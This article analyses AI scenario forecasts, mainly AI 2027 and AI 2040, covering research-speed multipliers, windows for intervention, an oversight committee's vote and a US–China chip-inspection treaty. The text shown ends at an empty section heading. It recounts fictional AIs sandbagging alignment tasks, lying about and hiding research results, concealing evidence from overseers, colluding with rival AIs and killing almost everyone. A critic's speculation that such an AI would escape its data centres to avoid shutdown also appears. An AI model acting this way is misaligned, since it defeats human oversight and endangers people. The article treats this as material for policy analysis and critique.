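# Scenario forecasts of rapid AI progress and the window for intervention

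## Scenario forecasts, decision points and closing windows

A scenario forecast is a dated, causally connected story of one possible future that its authors consider likely enough to plan for. Since 2021, several researchers have written such stories about artificial intelligence (AI). Most cover the few years in which AI goes from useful assistant to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. They include specific months, budgets and chip counts, and at some points a president or a company's leadership must choose between options that will not both be available a year later.

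The best-known scenario forecast is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and then finds signs that it has built misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026. In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down. Both texts are partly policy papers, and people argue about them as such.

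### Scenarios, odds, plans and games

Planners took the word "scenario" from film and theatre. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, analysts in the 1940s and 1950s, chiefly at the research institute RAND, adapted war games to study international crises. They used the word for a sketch of the situation that players had to respond to. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell brought the method into business planning, and climate researchers adopted it later.

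Scenario planners generally denied that they were predicting anything. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, valued scenarios because they give the analyst a feeling for "the branching points dependent upon critical choices", and answered the charge that they were unrealistic by saying that nobody should use them as predictions. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program treats scenarios as carrying less confidence than forecasts or projections, and notes that planners usually write two to seven at a time so that the spread between them represents the uncertainty.

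*AI 2027* departs from this convention. It follows a single path until late in the story, then splits into two endings, and the AI Futures Project gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". The team chose 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work. But their median dates, by which each of them thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The most likely year can easily have a probability below 50%, so the title is not a promise that AGI will arrive in 2027.

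A probability forecast gives odds or a date without describing how the event would come about. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The same survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, so the date depends heavily on which question is asked. Sarma and colleagues also explain that officials make so little use of such forecasts because an official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance learns almost nothing about whether a given action would raise or lower that chance.

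A scenario shows how events cause one another, so a reader can ask what would follow if somebody acted differently. But it also obscures how likely those events are. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes that one cannot very well write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", and that a reader cannot easily tell the confident parts of a story from the guesses.

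A prescriptive scenario describes what should happen in order to test a policy, and its writers need not expect it to happen. *AI 2040* is a prescriptive scenario that also contains forecasts. The AI Futures Project calls it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" and does not expect governments to adopt the plan, but the team does predict what would follow if they did. A critic can therefore reject the forecast while liking the policy, or the reverse. The scenario came out of what the team calls scenario scrutiny, which means testing a policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. It is a bad sign for the policy if nobody can write that story, but the team says that writing one shows only that the policy meets a minimum standard.

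*AI 2027* also mixes forecast and prescription. The team wrote the catastrophic ending first, without aiming for a particular result. They then wrote the hopeful ending, which they found harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. Climate planners would call this backcasting, which means choosing a desirable end state and looking for a path to it. The catastrophic ending is therefore more of a forecast than the hopeful one, whether or not one finds it plausible.

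In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies and AIs through a scenario, and their choices determine the ending. The version described in the AI Futures Project's *About Us* lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. The group has run it more than 30 times, and about 25 such exercises informed *AI 2027*. Results vary a lot, but most runs end in superintelligence, sometimes without governments ever noticing what was happening, and a few end in a world war. The organisers set the start late, in April 2027 of the scenario, when a US company has just automated coding and China has stolen the system. They think major government intervention is unlikely before that stage. An exercise that starts there cannot show what anyone might have achieved in 2026.

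### Whose window, and for what

A decision point is a moment in a scenario when an identified actor's choice changes the outcome. A window for intervention is the period in which a given actor can still change the outcome by taking a given measure. The point of no return comes when human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice.

The point at which people can no longer change course may pass without any visible sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes it from the date at which AI reaches some capability and the date at which AIs are visibly in charge, and expects people to lose the ability to change course gradually. In the catastrophic ending of *AI 2027*, the US government comes to depend on its AI so heavily that it is very unlikely to shut the system down. This happens while the economy is booming and nobody has been hurt. The killing comes later,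 when it is too late to prevent it.

"When does the window close?" has no answer until one adds whose window, and for what measure. Several close in *AI 2027* at different times:

- In February 2027 the President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. Chinese agents steal the company's model anyway, and no later security measure can bring it back.
- In July the rival US companies lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain. They are too late, because OpenBrain already has the President's support.
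- In August Chinese diplomats, whose country is losing the race, sound out the Americans about arms control and get nowhere.
- Britain's AI safety institute has a deal to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only outside release as deployment and keeps its best models in-house. That window never opens.

After these events, OpenBrain's leadership and a few senior defence officials can still decide to shelve the newest model and go back to an older one. This option remains open because it is simple and requires no legislation or agreement with another country.

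A treaty needs much more in place beforehand. The obvious candidate is a verified slowdown, an international agreement to develop AI more slowly, with inspection of chips and research. When the AI Futures Project began drafting its prescriptive scenario, it wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had automated coding. The team then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so they added a crash programme to build it earlier in the scenario. The treaty's window therefore depends on work that has to begin years before the signing, and a government that waits until it is frightened may have no way to inspect compliance with the treaty it signs. The window for pacing at home, meaning rules that slow frontier AI development without stopping it, depends instead on a legislature or regulator with the power to act and companies that cannot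 simply ignore it.

The company's window is also limited, because a company that pauses alone uses up its lead over its nearest rival. In *AI 2027*, that lead is about two months by late summer, and it would have been longer if the Chinese theft had failed. One actor's missed chance to stop the theft in February therefore leaves another less time to act in the autumn.

### The R&D multiplier

In these scenarios, windows for intervention close quickly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that produces better AI, and the better AI does the research faster. Mowshowitz points out that this process has no exact starting point. AI first helps with a little of the work, then with most of it, until people contribute almost nothing.

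*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to *AI 2027*, uses the R&D multiplier to measure how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. If a company learns as much in one week with AI as it would have learned in five weeks without, its multiplier is 5. With AI help, a year's worth of ordinary research takes one year divided by the multiplier.

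| Milestone in *AI 2027* | Date in the race ending | Multiplier | Time for a year of ordinary research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder in AI research, but faster and in many copies | March 2027 | 4 | 3 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research tasks | August 2027 | 25 | about 2 weeks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 | about a day and a half |
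| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | under four and a half hours |

(The supplement gives 5 for the first row and the scenario gives 4, but this difference matters little.) The second milestone, usually shortened to SAR, also appears in newer forecasts, where it means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Those forecasts often pair it with Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work.

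The higher the research multiplier, the more research the company can do during a delay of a given length. If a parliament needs six months to pass a law, a multiplier of 4 lets the company do two years' worth of research at the ordinary pace in that time. A multiplier of 25 gives twelve and a half years' worth, and 250 would give 125 years' worth, if there were that much left to discover.

These multipliers are estimates about systems that did not exist when Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote. They suppose that the superhuman coder makes writing code about a hundred times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster, because experiments still take time to run and somebody still has to decide which to run next. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes this kind of limit. If a fifth of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can never go more than five times faster,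 however fast the rest becomes.

Some critics apply the same law to the higher multipliers and conclude that they are impossible. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the cap holds only if researchers keep doing the same experiments. An AI with better judgement would choose more informative ones and learn more from each hour of waiting. This reply is logically sound, but it depends entirely on how much better than a person an AI could be at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that largely by extrapolating from a small survey of researchers at AI companies, in which the best researchers came out about three times as good as the median.

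Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long each step would take people working without AI help and with a fixed stock of chips. They estimate about 4 years from coder to researcher (with a 15 percent chance that the first system is already both), then 19 years for the next step and 95 for the last. The critical essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* adds these up to well over a century. The AI speedups they assume reduce the total to roughly a year. For example, the 19 years of work in the middle step would take nine months at 25 times normal speed and four weeks at 250 times. Because the speed rises from one to the other during the step, their median is about four months. Their 80 percent range for the 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast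 rests substantially on intuitive judgement.

### What the multiplier leaves out

The multiplier covers only algorithms, meaning better methods for turning computing power into capable AI, and it accounts for the time that experiments take. It excludes the production of more chips, which the AI Futures Project credits with the other half of recent progress and which does not speed up when a laboratory's research does. If chip production keeps its normal pace, a multiplier of 4 makes total progress about 2.5 times faster (half of 4 plus half of 1), which the team rounds down to "roughly 2x". A year of total progress then takes nearly five months at a multiplier of 4, about four weeks at 25 and about three days at 250. These times are roughly double the ones in the table.

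Research also runs out of easy discoveries. The team gives the example of the cost of training a given model, which had been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five or ten times before it hit a limit. So a high multiplier means a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, and one cannot extrapolate it over decades.

Outside the laboratory, tasks such as passing a law, negotiating a treaty, hiring inspectors and laying a power line take about as long at a research multiplier of 25 as at 1. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon gives OpenBrain's staff two months to obtain security clearances, which is quick by government standards. By June the multiplier is 10, so two months is enough time for twenty months of algorithmic research at the ordinary pace.

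The slowness of the physical world also delays the AI. In the catastrophic ending, it can't do without people until they have built it enough robots. A laboratory could therefore reach a multiplier of 250 some time before the point of no return, or after it if officials had already handed their judgement over to the AI. The multiplier measures the speed of research, but when people lose control depends on other things too. This is one reason forecasters who agree about the research can disagree about the window for intervention.

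### From a blog post to a treaty plan

The AI branch of the genre more or less starts with *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit, wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 taking that history as given, and continued the same way through 2026. He complained that most storytellers pick an ending and arrange events to reach it, and he wanted to work forwards instead. The post follows a single path. He meant to continue to "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." and published the first five years to get feedback.

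Kokotajlo's post held up well for something so specific. It predicted chatbots, AI that reasons by writing notes to itself, and American limits on chip exports to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists misses: the export limits came in 2022, not 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda did not arrive. Scott Alexander, who runs the blog, is hardly a neutral judge, since he rewrote *AI 2027* for readability. Kokotajlo's post also stopped just before the years in which governments would have had to make decisions, so its record is some evidence that he can forecast technology but very little evidence that he can forecast politics.

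*Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, reached a far larger audience. It is half forecast and half call to action. Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and he expected automated researchers to speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold, fitting a decade of it into a year or less. He predicted that the US government would take charge of a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he wanted America to win. By the time the essay came out, he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he had a financial stake in the thesis.

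*AI 2027* applied Kokotajlo's method to the years he had left out and added a fork leading to different endings. Others have written several scenarios instead of one. CFG, a European think tank, published a set of year-by-year scenarios with multiple endings and marked the decision points for policymakers. This approach is closer to Shell's older practice. *AI 2040* then used the scenario format to make a proposal rather than give a warning.

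The AI Futures Project, which wrote both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, is a small nonprofit that accepts donations. Its director, Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and, when he left, called for more openness from the leading AI companies. Eli Lifland has the top all-time score in RAND's forecasting tournament. Thomas Larsen founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean specialises in chip production. Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt joined them as authors for *AI 2040*. The team has good forecasting records and firm views about what governments should do. Those views are a reason to read its forecasts closely, but hardly a reason to dismiss them. To its credit, the team offered critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

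They also keep probability forecasts alongside the stories, which they revise. In July 2025 they pushed their median date for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for a similar milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028, and he has changed it since. *AI 2027* itself still has the dates it was published with in April 2025.

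### Two disputes

Writers disagree first about when the window for intervention is open and who can act in it. In *AI 2027* it comes late, and only a handful of people in one company and the Pentagon can act. In *AI 2040* two governments have to act before rapid AI progress starts, and others must have built the inspection equipment before that. Other writers look to domestic rules, or to a front-runner that uses its lead to work on safety, and some doubt that any one moment decides very much.

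The second is whether scenarios change what decision-makers do. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo in 2026, wrote that millions had read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President Vance, but a politician can read a story and change nothing. A sceptic can add that the scenario assumes its conclusion. Anyone who assumes a multiplier of 25 in August and 250 in November has already assumed that Congress will act too late, and sixty pages of narrative add no evidence for it. Kahn would have answered that writing a story forces the author to deal with details he could skip in an abstract argument. The missing inspection technology is a fair example, because the AI Futures Project changed its own priorities after trying to write the treaty scene. It is much less clear that a scenario has ever changed the priorities of someone with the power to sign the treaty.

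## The view that one late decision settles the outcome

In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten votes in October 2027 on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against the company that built it. If they vote to continue, nearly everyone is dead by the middle of 2030, and if they vote to slow down, people go on to settle the solar system. People make many other choices before and after October, and some of them look at least as important. But the story branches only at this vote, so a reader could easily conclude that the vote alone decides the outcome.

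### How OpenBrain gets to October

In late 2025, OpenBrain decides to prioritize making its models good at AI research, because it wants to outrun both China and its American rivals. Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster by early 2026, and Agent-2 triples the pace of that progress in January 2027. By March, the company is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. The remaining staff mostly manage the AIs and help decide which experiments to run.

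In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain does not release Agent-2, partly because its safety team has found that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and partly because the company prefers to use it for research. The people who know what the model can do are 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies. Ten of the staff work on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), and none of the officials comes from Congress.

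Chinese intelligence expects only one chance to steal a model, because OpenBrain will tighten security afterwards. It decides against taking Agent-1 and waits for a better model. In February 2027, attackers use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2 in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit that runs a podcast, that a theft of this kind is "quite plausible".

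The President's advisers have just talked him out of nationalising OpenBrain. After the theft, he puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. The attacks do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing power to a hardened site. By August, the White House is wiretapping OpenBrain's employees and has asked the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. A small group of officials also considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency system to shut down any data centre where something suspicious turns up.

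### The evidence and the vote

Agent-4 arrives in September and is better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain trained it to succeed at hard tasks but could check its honesty in only a few areas, so it ends up caring about research progress and influence and treating OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance. It plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4.

The alignment team has three reasons to suspect Agent-4. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Detectors that read the model's internal activity also keep finding thoughts about deception and takeover. And when the team builds deliberately misaligned models as a test, OpenBrain's methods can't reliably detect or fix the misalignment. But the detectors also give false alarms, and the test shows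 only that OpenBrain would miss a problem if there were one.

In the AI Futures Project's short summary of the story, researchers catch the AI lying about its interpretability research (work on reading what goes on inside a neural network) before anyone votes. This makes the case look stronger than it does in the full story, where they only suspect the AI of lying at this stage.

The safety team asks OpenBrain's leaders to shelve Agent-4, and they are interested but do not do it. Then somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain is getting too powerful, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The worried researchers can brief this committee, but OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence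 officials make the decision, and they would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

Opponents of a slowdown argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. America could keep its lead through a slowdown only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

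The vote is 6–4 in both endings, for continuing in one and for slowing down in the other, so two members changing their minds would reverse the result. The team does not reveal who votes which way. It attributes the result in the hopeful ending to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment, but the public is just as angry in the other ending, and nothing in the plot explains why the votes differ.

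### If the committee votes to continue

OpenBrain edits its rules, retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. Agent-5 has read the company's messages, so it knows what evidence would make the committee stop, and it makes sure none appears. The AI Futures Project says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, since many important people already want to believe it is safe.

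A month after the October vote, China's leader, whose own experts have frightened him about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and he turns the offer down. Even in December, people could probably still switch Agent-5 off if they tried, and the team describes that month as the last in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. So on the team's own account, the October vote is not the last chance.

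In 2028 the armed forces adopt Agent-5 to keep up with China, and by the end of the year new factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it, although the human negotiators think it will serve both nations. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 uses biological weapons to kill almost everyone.

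### If the committee votes to slow down

Before switching Agent-4 off, the committee locks the shared memory that its copies have been using to coordinate, so that they have to write to each other in English. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The copies cannot agree on a story, so they tell contradictory lies. From these the researchers work out that Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability and was hiding the results. The committee did not have this proof in October, and gets it only because it chose to slow down before it had proof.

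OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but it can't plot without somebody noticing. Researchers then try many training methods, reading each model's thoughts to check whether it has adopted the rules, and by January they have Safer-2, which is aligned.

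Meanwhile the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders accept this in return for a place in the merged project. OpenBrain has lost its lead over China by December, but the added computing power lets it slowly pull ahead again.

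OpenBrain then goes back to racing. In February 2028, Safer-3 sets out the President's options, including a deal with China, and he chooses to try to win outright. In April, some of the alignment team beg for more time before OpenBrain goes further with Safer-4, which is superintelligent, but they don't get it. The slowdown has delayed superintelligence by about four months.

In July, DeepCent's misaligned AI secretly offers to betray China in return for resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and tells the White House, while DeepCent's AI gives Beijing a cover story about a peace treaty.

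| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Stays in use after quick fixes | Loses its shared memory, then OpenBrain shuts it down |
| Next models | Agent-5, which serves Agent-4 | Safer-1 to Safer-4, starting from readable reasoning |
| Alignment researchers | About ten with full access | Several dozen more at once, hundreds by January |
| Computing power | No merger with rivals | OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50% |
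| Lead over China | Grows from two months to three | Gone by December, then slowly regained |
| Slowdown treaty | China offers, the President refuses | Diplomats discuss one, nothing happens |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Deal between the AIs | 2029, both misaligned | July 2028, only the Chinese one misaligned |
| 2030 | The AI kills almost everyone | A bloodless coup topples China's government, and the US leads a world federation |
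| Who ends up in control | The AIs | The Oversight Committee, at least at first |

For most of 2028, an ordinary citizen could not tell which of the scenario's two endings they were living in. Both endings describe the economy in almost the same words. Growth is spectacular, and AIs in government handle the job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced.

### Why the fork comes so late

The plot and the notes give several reasons for an October fork. Officials find AI easy to dismiss while it is only doubling or tripling the speed of research, and the White House does not take it fully seriously until August. The AI Futures Project thinks Congress and the courts could not step in because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. The team also describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned and Agent-3 as misaligned but not plotting against anyone,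 so an investigation before September would have found no scheme to stop. By the following January it would be too late. If all of this is right, the useful window lasts about four months, from September to December.

The team's writing method also made the story branch late. They worked forwards one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, and they scrapped the result and started again many times, with comments from over 100 people. They wrote the hopeful branch last, "starting from roughly the same premises", after writing every earlier period with nobody stopping the race.

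A story that always takes the most likely next step tends to understate the chance that somebody acts. The AI Futures Project accepts this point about accidents. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30 percent chance, none of them belongs in the most likely story, yet there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one happens (assuming they are independent). The same applies to political decisions. Suppose officials had a 15 percent chance of stepping in effectively at each of six earlier moments. In the most likely story they would fail all six times, yet they would have a better than 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once. These numbers are only illustrative, and the real chances may be much lower or be correlated. Still, the most likely single path can have a late fork even if an earlier intervention is more likely than not.

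The team doesn't claim that anyone should wait until October. It says *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and hopes none of this happens. It endorses slowing down over racing, but rejects many of the other decisions in both endings. It describes the hopeful ending as a way to "muddle through" with luck, hard technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles. In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called that ending a "terrifying path" and said it was not one to aim for.

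### Harms and the miracles

Max Harms thinks that even this gives the hopeful ending too much credit. Harms wrote *Thoughts on AI 2027* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In the essay, Harms admires the scenario and finds the race ending realistic, but says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Harms accepts that this ending isn't meant to be realistic and calls it an exercise in hope.

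Several of these miracles concern Agent-4. Harms expects it to have read *AI 2027* and to know that a committee might shut it down, so it would escape its data centres in advance and set up contingencies that trigger if anyone turns it off. Several countries would be glad to host it. Other miracles concern governments and developers. Harms doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, because leaders used to managing humans would ask for better oversight without seeing the need for a different kind of mind. If one country rolled back its models, the other would overtake it. If both paused, Harms expects developers who opposed the pause to take their models abroad, and both governments to continue research in secret.

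Harms also raises a technical objection in notes for MIRI. In the scenario, OpenBrain finds a good training method by reading models' thoughts and keeping whatever makes those thoughts look right. This selects for thoughts that look right, so a model that has learned to hide its plans would also pass. Harms approves of the scenario's precautions, such as never training a model directly to make its reasoning look nice. These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the researchers still choose among methods by what they read.

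In its reply to critics, the AI Futures Project answered Harms on several other points, such as whether one company would be ahead, but left the miracles off its list of his points. The closest thing to an answer is Kokotajlo's reply to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had asked why Agent-4 lets the committee lock its memory without resisting. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 finds out, and said that trying to escape earlier would have been very risky. He added that Agent-4 does win by persuasion in the race ending, so the objection could be a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

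That concedes a good deal, and the team also admits to "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" in the scenario's appendices, so the two sides mostly disagree about how optimistic the ending is. The team thinks Agent-4 has more to lose by running and being noticed than by staying put. This makes sense if Agent-4 expects the committee to trust it. But the vote is nearly even, which strengthens Harms's objection, because an AI that thought it had a fifty-fifty chance of being shut down might well prefer to run.

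### Choices that get no branch of their own

The team says that it explored many other branches and invites readers to write their own. Several earlier moments would make good starting points.

The theft that cut into OpenBrain's lead might have failed if the company had closed many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres a few months sooner. In 2026 its security staff are capable, but the company mostly blocks any measure that would slow research. It closes the connections only after the theft. This makes the next model much harder to steal and, according to the AI Futures Project, slows progress relatively little.

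Another is OpenBrain's decision in March 2027 to let its models stop reasoning in text. A model that reasons in text passes along about 17 bits of information with each word. Agent-3 instead passes its internal numbers back to itself, which can carry over a thousand times as much information but which people cannot read. The story presents this as a technical breakthrough and shows nobody weighing it as a safety decision. The AI Futures Project writes in a side note that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly honest English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The slowdown ending turns out better largely because OpenBrain reverses this choice seven months later, when doing so means losing its lead. A rule in March against unreadable reasoning would have required less sacrifice, though OpenBrain's rivals would have needed to follow it too.

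The leak matters at least as much as the vote. OpenBrain's leaders had already heard the evidence in September and carried on. Without the whistleblower there would have been no public outcry in October and probably no committee. In May the company had sidelined or fired staff who sympathised with AI safety, fearing that they might leak information. Legal protection for whistleblowers, passed a year or two earlier, might do more for the outcome than anything the committee members could learn before the meeting.

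### Why the good ending leaves a committee in charge

An aligned superintelligence does what somebody wants, and much of the slowdown ending is about who that is. OpenBrain's written rules are vague but seem to put the company's leadership at the top of the chain of command. Some people in the project privately fantasise about taking over the world. One way to do it would be to put secret instructions in the AI's training, but the resulting loyalty is much harder to hide now that people can read the models' reasoning.

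The committee, which by now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials including the President, formalizes its power. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's rules, and its orders outrank those of any one member. Every member can read the logs of what the others ask the AI. These precautions are sensible, but they protect the members from one another and leave everyone else with almost no protection from the committee. During the 2028 election, the committee gives both parties equal access to the AI, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might otherwise talk to the press. When the opposition candidate says that Congress should control the AIs, the Vice President replies that Congress is too slow, which mostly satisfies the public.

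The committee holds this power for much the same reasons that it got the vote. Secrecy and speed had kept everyone else out, and slowing down for a few months did not change that. The AI Futures Project lists measures that would help, such as training military AIs to refuse to take part in coups and giving broad groups of people access to the same capabilities. However, people who hold this power would have to adopt these limits on it.

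The team does not think the arrangement can last. People would eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back, and its members would have to give it up or use the AIs to subvert democracy. A divided committee might let Congress in, and power could spread from there. But some members might fear what a superintelligent investigator would find out about how they rose, and the AI could offer them a safer route to permanent power than anyone has ever had. The team considers both outcomes plausible. Rodriguez and Cox more bluntly describe *AI 2027* as ending in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The team thinks the members would most likely have settled their own power struggle in 2028, and by 2030 they would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if nobody outside the committee did.

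## The view that governments must agree a slowdown in advance

The slowdown in *AI 2027* delays superintelligence by about four months, and by the time the committee votes for it, a dangerous AI is already at work inside the company. In *AI 2040*, governments make the decision, and they make it at an earlier stage. The United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan A and admits that even in its own scenario the deal comes "only in the nick of time".

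The team wrote the scenario under an unusual rule, which Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A*. America "makes only good choices", while every other country behaves as it naturally would, including trying to thwart America when that serves its interests. (Alexander contributed some of the writing, though the team does not list him as an author.) The scenario can therefore test whether China would sign a deal and whether the deal would survive cheating, but it assumes that an American president would offer one.

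### The President's choice

By 2028 in the scenario, AI dominates American politics, and both presidential candidates keep trying out more dramatic ideas for dealing with it. A series of shocks, like the one over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, has convinced the government that it has no control while the race continues. Its analysts also insist that China would pull ahead if America slowed down alone. The next president has five options, which Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, describes as a deal, sabotage, slowdown, racing and shutdown:

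- Plan A is a deal with China to slow down, with inspections on both sides.
- Plan B is to hold back China's AI projects, by sabotage if necessary, so that America has a longer lead and can afford to be more careful.
- Plan C is to slow down without a deal, for as long as America's existing lead allows.
- Plan D is to keep racing.
- Plan S is to stop work on more capable AI altogether, for years or possibly decades.

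The AI Futures Project expects Plan D to end in extinction or dictatorship. It doubts that the winner of a race would have much of a lead or would use it to slow down. This is also an argument against Plan C, though that plan has serious defenders. The team suspects that the heads of the AI companies understand the danger but continue because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals.

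One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post noticed that a government takeover of the AI companies was missing from the options. The reader argued that when an issue dominates an election, the candidate with the simplest solution wins, and that nationalising unpopular companies is simpler than a treaty with China. The omission is odd, since the president in *AI 2027* seriously considers a takeover.

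The 2029 date also fits poorly with Kokotajlo's own forecast. In July 2026 his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox. If he is right, there is about an even chance that AI research will already be fully automated when a president takes office in January 2029. The team chose 2029 because a story needs dates, but they would like governments to adopt something like Plan A sooner.

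### Finding the chips

The deal starts with chips because few companies can make them. A handful of firms, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and a few factories in Taiwan, China and the United States produce them. The two governments order all of these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and they send auditors to check that they comply. Chips already in use are harder to control, but most of them sit in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. Alexander reports that the team estimates inspectors could find 98.5 percent. Each country then moves its chips to licensed data centres that the other can inspect.

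Smuggling gives some idea of how hard this would be. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Inspectors could find the chips that Chinese companies rent remotely, because those sit in data centres abroad, but smuggled chips would be harder to find. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traces other restricted chips through Chinese universities and Southeast Asian ports. Sales records that end with a middleman in Malaysia would give inspectors little help in finding the chips. However, American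 officials have had to look for these chips without anyone on the ground in China, and the deal would let them in.

Alexander applies the figure of 1.5 percent for missing chips both to all existing chips and to China's, and the difference matters. If China had a tenth of the world's chips, 1.5 percent of the world's total would be 15 percent of China's. That larger share would be harder to hide, but China could do more with it.

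A hidden project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the deal, according to a member of the Plan A team in the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026). Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that ten times less computing power makes runaway AI progress six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds further down, then with 30 times less, progress that takes one year at full power would take about fourteen years, with a range of six to twenty-two.

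The team estimates about a 10 percent chance that a hidden project will reach TED-AI (better than top human experts at nearly everything) before 2040 without being detected. Larsen says team members had different intuitions about this while writing and remain very uncertain.

### Inspection and open research

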